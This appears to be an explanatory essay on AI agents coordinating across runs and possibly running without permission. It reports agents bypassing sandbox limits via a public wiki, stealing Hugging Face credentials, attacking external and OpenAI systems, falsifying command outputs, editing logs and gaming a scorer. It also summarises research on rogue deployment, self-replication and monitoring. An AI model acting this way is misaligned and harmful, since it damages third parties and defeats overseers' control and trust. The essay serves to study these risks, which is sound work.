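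The researchers reconstructed about 18,000 posts, which came from agents with 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). TechSpot reports 14,666 edits and 3,103 names in the dataset the researchers published. Both counts average about five posts per name.

The agents had a web research task, usually with five timed questions. OpenAI had apparently meant them to read websites but not write to them, and they got around this restriction. One agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds, and then 65 seconds for the second question. If each later round had the same break and time limit as the second, the whole run would have taken about three and a quarter hours, ending when the agent answered the last question or ran out of time. This is a guess based on the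 posts, because only OpenAI has the full records.

Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so the wiki could be very useful to an agent with 65 seconds to reply. Agents asked each other for answers, pooled their results and posted lists of useful links. They also shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions. One agent posted a method, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had worked. Agents often put a date in their names, which helped tell them apart because each seems to have been told it was running on a different day.

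*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first lists of links on DseWiki to 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up the spam on 2 June, but the agents kept posting and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, an agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It copied a page under a name beginning with ZZZ so that the copy would last longer, and posted a notice with the copy's location.

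The agent may have wanted to keep the page for later agents, or it may have needed the page for its own use an hour later. The posts don't show which, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen the agents' reasoning.

The joint effort lasted about four weeks, probably much longer than any one agent ran. It stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after people at OpenAI apparently began visiting the pages. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. One more burst of edits, on a different topic, came on 1 and 2 July.

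It isn't clear how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have put knowledge of the site into the weights, which would have led later runs to the wiki for answers. But he also thinks the agents searched for this type of site, so some may have found it independently.

The wiki may not be the only such site. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had found at least 14 sites with similar traces by 10 September. Most were small and unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

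### A message board inside OpenAI

The other case also began in May. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave agents training tasks that should have been impossible under the rules, and the agents started saving notes where other agents could read them. OpenAI says it meant to keep agents isolated in most training and testing, but let them delegate work to other agents in a fraction of cases.

OpenAI had several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to an improvised message board. The staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had built a new board.

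Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed account of what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

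The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can break into a program by using one specified flaw. To prove success, the agent has to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with different budgets. Many ran for several days, and their records often contained many millions of tokens. They were short-lived only compared with a plan that takes months. A run could end when the agent submitted its answer, used up its budget or crashed its own environment. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but they don't know why.

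### What the agents passed on

An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main board late on 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them soon proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the program, and another confirmed that it worked.

About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes and received a file of findings and unfinished projects. It thought of the founder as its predecessor and became the board's main coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

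This is the clearest handover in either case, but the founder was still running that afternoon, when it tested another agent's discovery. The two runs overlapped, so the newcomer could ask questions as well as read notes.

The board also helped agents that kept running. When an agent's environment crashed and restarted from an earlier state, the agent lost its memory of recent work, but its messages on the board remained. So some agents began to save copies of their notes there.

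The agents developed conventions as the board grew. Nearly all messages began with "zz", which put them at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work. One agent wanted to replace another agent's missing file. It looked up how a similar case had gone, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal.

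Some conventions arose more than once. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have invented mailboxes independently, and others used them. Roughly eight hours after that, an agent came across a third mailbox and copied the idea. By then the practice was spreading through the board, whereas the first two agents probably had the same idea because they were similar and faced the same problem.

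On 13 July, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically because anyone could post under another agent's name. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. Another group of agents later rediscovered the board and also began signing messages. The later group's use of signatures is better evidence of inheritance than the founder's handover, since most of the original agents had stopped by then.

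### The attack and its end

The attack grew out of the agents' research into how OpenAI would score them. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others changed plans to join in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Most of these agents faced the same problem as the agents whose messages they read, unlike the agents that distrusted public posts in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

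The mass shutdown on 12 July removed the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents fool a scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but some of them took this for a technical fault and decided to wait until the service recovered.

The wider effort lasted longer than the attack. In their last hours under investigation, the remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) places the attack on those systems between 8 and 19 July.

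### Did some agents give up their own runs?

The investigation supports the claim that some agents gave up their own runs for the group. On 9 July, for example, one agent urged another to try to force its environment to restart. The second agent agreed, although the attempt could end its run, and posted its plan on the board. It never reported back, and its record ends just after the attempt. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

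In other experiments, an agent had to submit its answer early and stopped once it did, so it couldn't watch the scorer at work. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board while the scorer was running. Several agents tried this, and some remarked in their reasoning that they would never see the result but that it would help the others. Helping the others was a modest goal that extended beyond their own runs.

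The agents that volunteered usually had little to lose. Recruiters looked for those with little budget left. Many volunteers also believed they were "poisoned", meaning they had already seen the flag illegitimately and the scorer would fail them for it. When one agent wanted to delay an experiment, another reminded it that it was poisoned and told it to honour its commitment. The first agent appears to have agreed reluctantly.

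At least one agent was ready to give up much more. It had a very large budget left and worried about wasting its chance, but the others told it to go ahead. It decided that its own prospects were probably close to zero and called the sacrifice "rational". Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine the outcome of that experiment.

The agent that had proposed the reporting programs, however, prepared one for its own submission but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had decided that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

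Like the agents in the shutdown experiments, the volunteers mostly treated a run as a way to complete a task, and some were willing to end it once the task looked hopeless. They weren't motivated by a strong wish to keep running.

### Why they joined, and which agents refused

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

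| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Restarting or replacing the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

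The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues hadn't checked these classifications in detail, and they say the motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might read old records to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

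The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, though one agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but asked the board for consent first. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security.

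No agent warned a human, and a search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents raised their concerns with the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### What the agents got wrong about being recorded

Much of this effort rested on a mistake the agents made when they read the ExploitGym paper. They concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out within hours of joining the board. The "poisoned" agents lost nothing until they gave up their runs.

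Agents also tried to change their records. They found ways to make a command's recorded output differ from what had happened, and at least 96 records contain false outputs. All the false outputs that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. Some agents deleted or edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the real record, which was kept elsewhere, as those agents usually suspected.

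The agents were much less careful about what they wrote in their reasoning. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged, and agents freely wrote down plans to deceive a scorer even though their own theory implied that it might read those plans. OpenAI had recorded this reasoning, and the investigators read parts of it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to change their records to fool the automated scorer, and very few thought about hiding from people.

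These agents knew they were in a test and had identified the benchmark, so by the usual measures they had good situational awareness, but they were wrong about the facts their plan depended on. Hundreds of agents shared the error. The board seems to have helped it spread, since new agents learned about the supposed check from agents that already believed in it.

### How far to trust the investigations

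Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreement limited them to seven questions. It did not cover what had happened during training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they kept in mind how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

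Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that they sometimes didn't notice for a while. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. They can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them on purpose. They couldn't question the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

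The basic facts are better supported than the account of motives. The investigators had the messages themselves, and they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their records. Their account of motives depended on a model's reading of what other models had written.

In the wiki case, anyone can read most of the posts, but only OpenAI has access to the reasoning behind them. The researchers don't know whether the agents were in training or in a test.

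### A lasting project, or the same pressure on every agent?

The work on the scorer is the best evidence that a project can outlast its agents. On 9 July, several agents near the end of their budgets were the first to try to report on the scorer after they had stopped. The coordinator read about these attempts and put new agents in charge. They recruited more volunteers, so the work could continue after the first ones had stopped. Early on 11 July, after many failures, an agent sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to improve their own attempts.

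Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. If an experiment ends the run of the agent that tries it, only another agent can learn from the result. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

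There is stronger evidence that every agent was responding to the same pressure. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that no agent ever solved 198 of the 989 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An agent with an impossible task and a habit of looking for loopholes didn't need to inherit a goal from another agent. The coordinator turned away from the attack when it found no connection to the programs it was trying to replace.

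Agents also helped others to their own detriment, which the pressure to score well doesn't explain. Training may have contributed to this. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that such communication could let agents form a collective in which misaligned goals develop. The agents came to value general access and tools that might help their peers, but nearly everything they did was still aimed at passing their tests.

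The board's return on 8 July is also easier to explain by what the agents had in common. OpenAI had erased the old messages, and the agent that started the new board didn't know that others had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to create such boards since May. Erasing the notes removed the details of earlier work, but the tendency to leave notes remained in the models' weights.

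A very high rate of joining matters to the argument from short runs even if every agent had its own reason to join. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each later run continued a plan with probability 0.5. If that probability were 0.9, as it was for the agents already on the board when the attack began, four handovers in a row would succeed 66% of the time. But this plan served an aim the agents already had, so the 0.9 rate is weak evidence of how often they would continue a plan that did nothing for their own task.

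The agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July could provide better evidence. If they had continued their predecessors' projects after finishing their own tasks, or without any prospect of a better score, that would be hard to attribute to shared pressure. Wijk and colleagues noticed that these agents had adopted the signatures, but their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that period, so they didn't investigate what else the agents had adopted.

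## Could agents keep running without permission?

The agents on OpenAI's message board did many things without permission, but OpenAI had started them on its own computers and could stop them by ending a process. To continue after that, they would have needed a hiding place on those computers or resources that OpenAI didn't control. METR uses the term *rogue deployment* for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment needs four things:

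- *Computing power.* Something has to store the agent's files and run the program that calls the model.
- *Access to a model.* The agent needs either a copy of the weights or an account with a service that runs the model.
- *Money or someone else's account.* Computers and model services cost money, unless the agent uses resources that another person pays for.
- *Survival of a search.* Once people notice the agent, they will look for it and try to shut it down.

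A gap in the first three needn't stop the agent permanently, since someone can restart it later from a saved record, but the agent can't end the gap on its own.

### Renting a model or copying one

An agent that uses a model through a service sends text over the internet and gets text back. A cheap laptop can do this, since the provider's machines run the model. The agent needs only a key, which works like a password, and someone to pay the bill.

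Running a copy of the weights takes much more. The files for Qwen3.5-122B, a fairly large open model, total about 119 gigabytes. Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown experiment with maths problems, ran this model on two high-end graphics processors, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The largest commercial models need more hardware, and their developers guard the weights. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) notes that copying a weight file takes few resources and is exact, but expects that a current large model's size and running cost would make it easy to detect if it spread secretly.

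The service is easier to use, but the provider can cancel the key or close the account. The agent's notes are then useless until another model reads them.

| Source of the model | What the agent must have | Who can cut it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A paid service | A key, a way to pay and a small computer | The provider, for every copy that uses the account |
| A copy of its own commercial weights | Access to guarded files and a lot of specialised hardware | Whoever controls the machines |
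| An open model | A download and at least one powerful processor | Whoever controls the machines |

Nobody can take back an open model once someone has downloaded it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. But an agent that moves from a commercial model to an open one keeps only its files, so it loses any goal that existed only in the old model's weights.

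An agent that can't access its own weights could in principle train a replacement. Hintze tried this by training a new model on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models. This took billions of tokens and days of computing. The new model learned the instructions for reproduction almost exactly, but only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze considers the method currently infeasible for large models, both technically and economically.

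### Agents inside AI companies

An agent that works for an AI company's staff already has most of what a rogue deployment needs. The company supplies the model and the computers, and the agent often works through an employee's account. The agent would still have to start a process that nobody authorised and keep it running.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents could keep running without permission at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR also drew on benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and published reports. It organised the evidence by means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the attempt could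 succeed despite the company's safeguards).

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

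The general reason is that the agents were much better at engineering than at strategy. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or accurate predictions of what an opponent would do. An agent hiding from investigators may get no feedback until they find it, when it is too late to correct a mistake.

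The video from 80,000 Hours describes an AI showing poor judgment in a different setting, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs had put it in charge of. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them as merchandise. A human investigator would notice much smaller oddities than this.

Hiding also gets harder as the agent does more. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile Claude would. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimated that if a rogue model took enough actions to achieve something meaningful, it would be caught within days, or weeks at most. That would be long enough for some harmful plans, but not for one that requires a year of continued action.

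Evidence about agents' motives also suggests that unauthorized deployments would be small and temporary. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5 to solve a problem, but the account it was supposed to use had run out of credit. It searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. Obtaining a resource that nobody had given it is a step towards running without permission, but the agent had no apparent use for the resource after the task. This resembles the tendency to finish tasks that explained most of the resistance to shutdown.

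METR had unusually good access, but the companies kept some control over what became public. Any of them could have left the project without anyone outside knowing, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

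The conclusions also apply to only one month. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

### Can a model copy itself?

An agent with copies in several places doesn't depend on any one machine. AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test some of the abilities an agent would need to make such copies. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, installing the model on the new machine, and keeping access to that machine. For example, an agent may have to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass a financial service's identity checks.

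The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on those tasks. The tasks are simplified and take place in controlled settings, and AISI thought the models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a model on a new machine and keeping access to that machine.

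A real attempt would also have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four stages and the agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would succeed about 13% of the time. The figures measure only the ability to replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

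Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the stages together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the program that runs it as an agent. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B because they had no access to their own weights.

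| Model | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The improvement within a year is striking, and Qwen3.6-27B needs only one high-end processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. But Opus 4.6's score doesn't mean the model can copy itself, because it would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic and then find enough hardware to run them.

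In a further experiment, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. Each copy passed on the original prompt, so every new run started with the same weights and instruction. The goal lasted through three handovers without any agent having to remember the previous run. The researchers set that goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would choose it.

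The researchers made the targets easy. Each server had the hardware to run a model, one simple weakness and no defences, and the agent already had its address. On the real internet, few servers have suitable processors, and an agent would have to find one that was both reachable and vulnerable. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it at scale.

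### Agents that pay their own way

An agent could also rent its computers legally, if it had the money. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a *self-sovereign agent* as a persistent AI system that plans and acts without ongoing human participation, gets the resources it needs to keep running, and pays its own costs. It also moves or copies itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change.

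Someone might start such an agent with full permission, to make a profit or as an experiment, and later lose the ability to stop it. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent keeps the goal its developer gave it. They describe four levels on the way there:

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it | What people have shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's resources | Ending the process or revoking its credentials | Ordinary use |
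| 2 | Earn at least as much as it costs to run | Shutting down its host or account | Some income, but little evidence of lasting profit |
| 3 | Start copies elsewhere faster than people remove them | Removing copies faster | Copying between prepared machines, with nobody trying to stop it |
| 4 | Also revise its own methods and code as conditions change | No single company or administrator | Parts of the process, but not reliable operation over a long period |

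To reach level 2, an agent needs an expected income that covers its model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The single processor that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $168 to $336 a week, so $200 could cover the lower end of that range. This assumes that the small model could do the same work and earn as much every week, and that the agent would have no other expenses.

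Agents have done worse in other tests. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, leading agents successfully completed only about 2.5% of the work from start to finish. Newer models may well do better, but 80,000 Hours describes a more recent trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. Four days is a short time to build a business, so this doesn't show that the model could never earn enough to cover its running costs.

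However, an agent may not need to earn anything for months. At $1 to $2 an hour, $5,000 pays for one processor for about three and a half to seven months. For a plan that lasts less than a year, a gift or a stolen account could therefore matter more than the ability to earn money.

Some agents already manage their own money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. Some of these agents survived and others died out. Special hardware can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who deployed it. According to the paper, such an agent's independence is a property of its infrastructure, so the deployer can't simply revoke it.

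*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) objects that a wallet automates an agent without making it autonomous, since operators can still shut down the model or servers it relies on. This seems right for an agent that rents its model. Nobody else can spend its money, but the money is useless if every provider refuses to serve the agent. Qu and colleagues also note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually meme coins, and that a change in one platform's rules could end that income.

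Copies would make an agent less dependent on any one provider. At level 3, the agent's line persists if copies produce new copies faster than people remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). Suppose every copy of Qwen3.6-27B tried to copy itself once an hour and succeeded a third of the time, as it did in Palisade's tests. The number of copies would grow if each lasted more than three hours on average. But if a copy found a suitable machine only once a month and people removed it after a week, it would leave about 0.23 successors on average, and the line would soon die out.

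A line of copies that grows on average can still die out early. If copies appear twice as fast as people remove them, and each copy's fate is independent, a line that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out. If it starts with ten, the chance is about 0.1%.

If all the copies of an agent use the same paid service, the provider can stop them all at once by closing their accounts. Copies that run an open model on separate machines don't depend on a single provider, so people would have to find and remove them one by one.

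## How do deployment practices lengthen or shorten an agent's life?

Nearly every agent runs because a person or company wants it to, and the same people decide when it stops. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft began ending each conversation with its chatbot after five questions.

### Bing Chat's five turns

Soon after Microsoft opened the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, to early users, some of them posted long conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or clingy. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of these cases, describes how the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other. A week and a half into the public demo, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply, and limited each user to 50 turns a day.

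Microsoft capped the length of conversations because very long chats could confuse the model, according to its post *The new Bing & Edge*. When a conversation reached the cap, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap therefore had little effect on most users, but it prevented the long conversations that had caused the trouble.

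Users complained, and within about a week Microsoft raised Bing Chat's limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On 8 March the limits rose to ten and 120, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*. By 1 June they were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. The longest permitted conversation had grown sixfold in three and a half months. Microsoft had treated the cap as a stopgap from the beginning, and loosened it as its confidence in the chatbot grew.

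Even with the cap, one conversation could also affect a later one through the web, where users were posting transcripts that Bing could find by searching. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published the chatbot's confidential instructions on Twitter. He later asked Bing what it knew about him in a new conversation, which started with nothing from the old one. Bing searched the web, found his posts, and called him a threat to its security and privacy.

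This would be a poor way to pass on a plan. Five turns are more than enough for a search, but the chatbot couldn't control what people posted or what a later user would ask.

### How long agents run now

Most chatbots and agents that people use today fit one of six types of deployment. The table combines usage data with cases described earlier. The lengths are only roughly comparable because developers measure different things.

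| Deployment | Typical length | Longest | What stays afterwards | Access | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single chat | Up to 5 turns, in Bing's early data | 50 messages or more in about 1% of Bing chats | The transcript | Often web search | The user or the provider |
| Chat with memory | About the same for each chat | Years, across many chats | Transcripts and saved facts about the user | Search, sometimes email or a calendar | The user, who can also delete the memory, or the provider |
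| Coding agent | 45 seconds between human messages | Over 45 minutes without a human message, in about one turn in a thousand | Code, notes and a log | Files and a command line | The user, the user's employer or the provider |
| Scheduled or always-on personal agent | One check or errand | Twelve weeks in the OpenLife experiment | Memory files and sent messages | Accounts, messages, sometimes money | The owner, the host or the model's provider |
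| Agent inside an AI company | Unclear | Days or even weeks | Code, results and shared notes | Internal code and a lot of computing power | The company |
| Training or test run | Depends on the task | Several days in the ExploitGym runs | A score, a log and, after training, a small change in the weights | Meant to be a sealed environment | The company or the tester |

The agents the public sees most have the shortest runs. The longest runs take place inside AI companies, where agents may also have access to the most valuable code and computers.

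A scheduled agent can work for months even if each run is short. Suppose a program starts an agent every half hour, gives it its notes, has it check an inbox and then ends the run. The agent would run 17,520 times a year, perhaps for less than a minute each time, and its owner would still think of the whole series as one assistant.

### What the usage data show

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the best public data on how long agents work alone. It measures turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. A run can contain many turns and can continue for days if a programmer keeps answering.

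The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

The rise was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concludes that the rise came partly from users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work, and that models could already handle more independence than people gave them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. Anthropic also cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

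If the overhang is real, the current length of runs is weak evidence of how long they could be, because users could make them much longer next month with the models they already have.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code requires approval for every action. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That works only while someone is watching, so it doesn't help when an agent runs unattended overnight.

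Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% from agents with some apparent human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

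These data have a larger gap, which is that Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same run. A company that sells access to a model may therefore not know whether a customer's agent has been working for a minute or a month. A provider that wanted to limit run length for all its customers would have to solve this problem first. Even then, a customer could get around the limit by having the agent's program start a new run with a summary of the old one.

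### Thirty thousand agents at once

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Together, they ran for a total of one year about every 18 minutes. The length of any one run barely limits how much such a group can do in a week.

The agents need automated oversight because people couldn't follow them all. Anthropic says that a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and picks out roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human.

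The company reported these figures itself, and they don't include how many harmful actions the monitors missed. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. The second system is still relevant to plans that outlast a run, because Anthropic designed the monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

### Why operators lengthen runs, and what ends them

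People run agents for longer mainly because some problems require it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model it had designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. An agent that has to stop after ten minutes can't try an approach for a day, find out why it fails and use the reason to choose the next one, unless someone or something passes that reason on to a later run.

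Supervision is the other reason, because approving each step takes a person's time and the number of steps grows with the task. Anthropic's sample showed some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An operator who sees interventions fall and success rise will naturally let the agent run longer next time.

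What stops a coding agent is usually quite mundane. When Anthropic sorted the reasons why Claude had stopped by itself, these were the most common:

- 35% to offer the user a choice between approaches
- 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information
- 13% to clarify a vague request
- 12% to ask for a missing password, key or permission
- 11% to get approval before acting

People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. So the length of an agent's turns depends on its training as well as on the user's patience. Training a model to ask fewer questions would lengthen its turns, even if the developer didn't change any limit.

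Cost ends the more ambitious runs. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from The Next Web, describes an Anthropic project in which nine agents worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 per agent per hour. At that rate, running one agent all year would cost about $197,000. A company might pay this for good research, but it would have reason to stop an agent that produced nothing. Other runs end because a program crashes, a server restarts, or the agent repeats the same mistake until its budget is gone.

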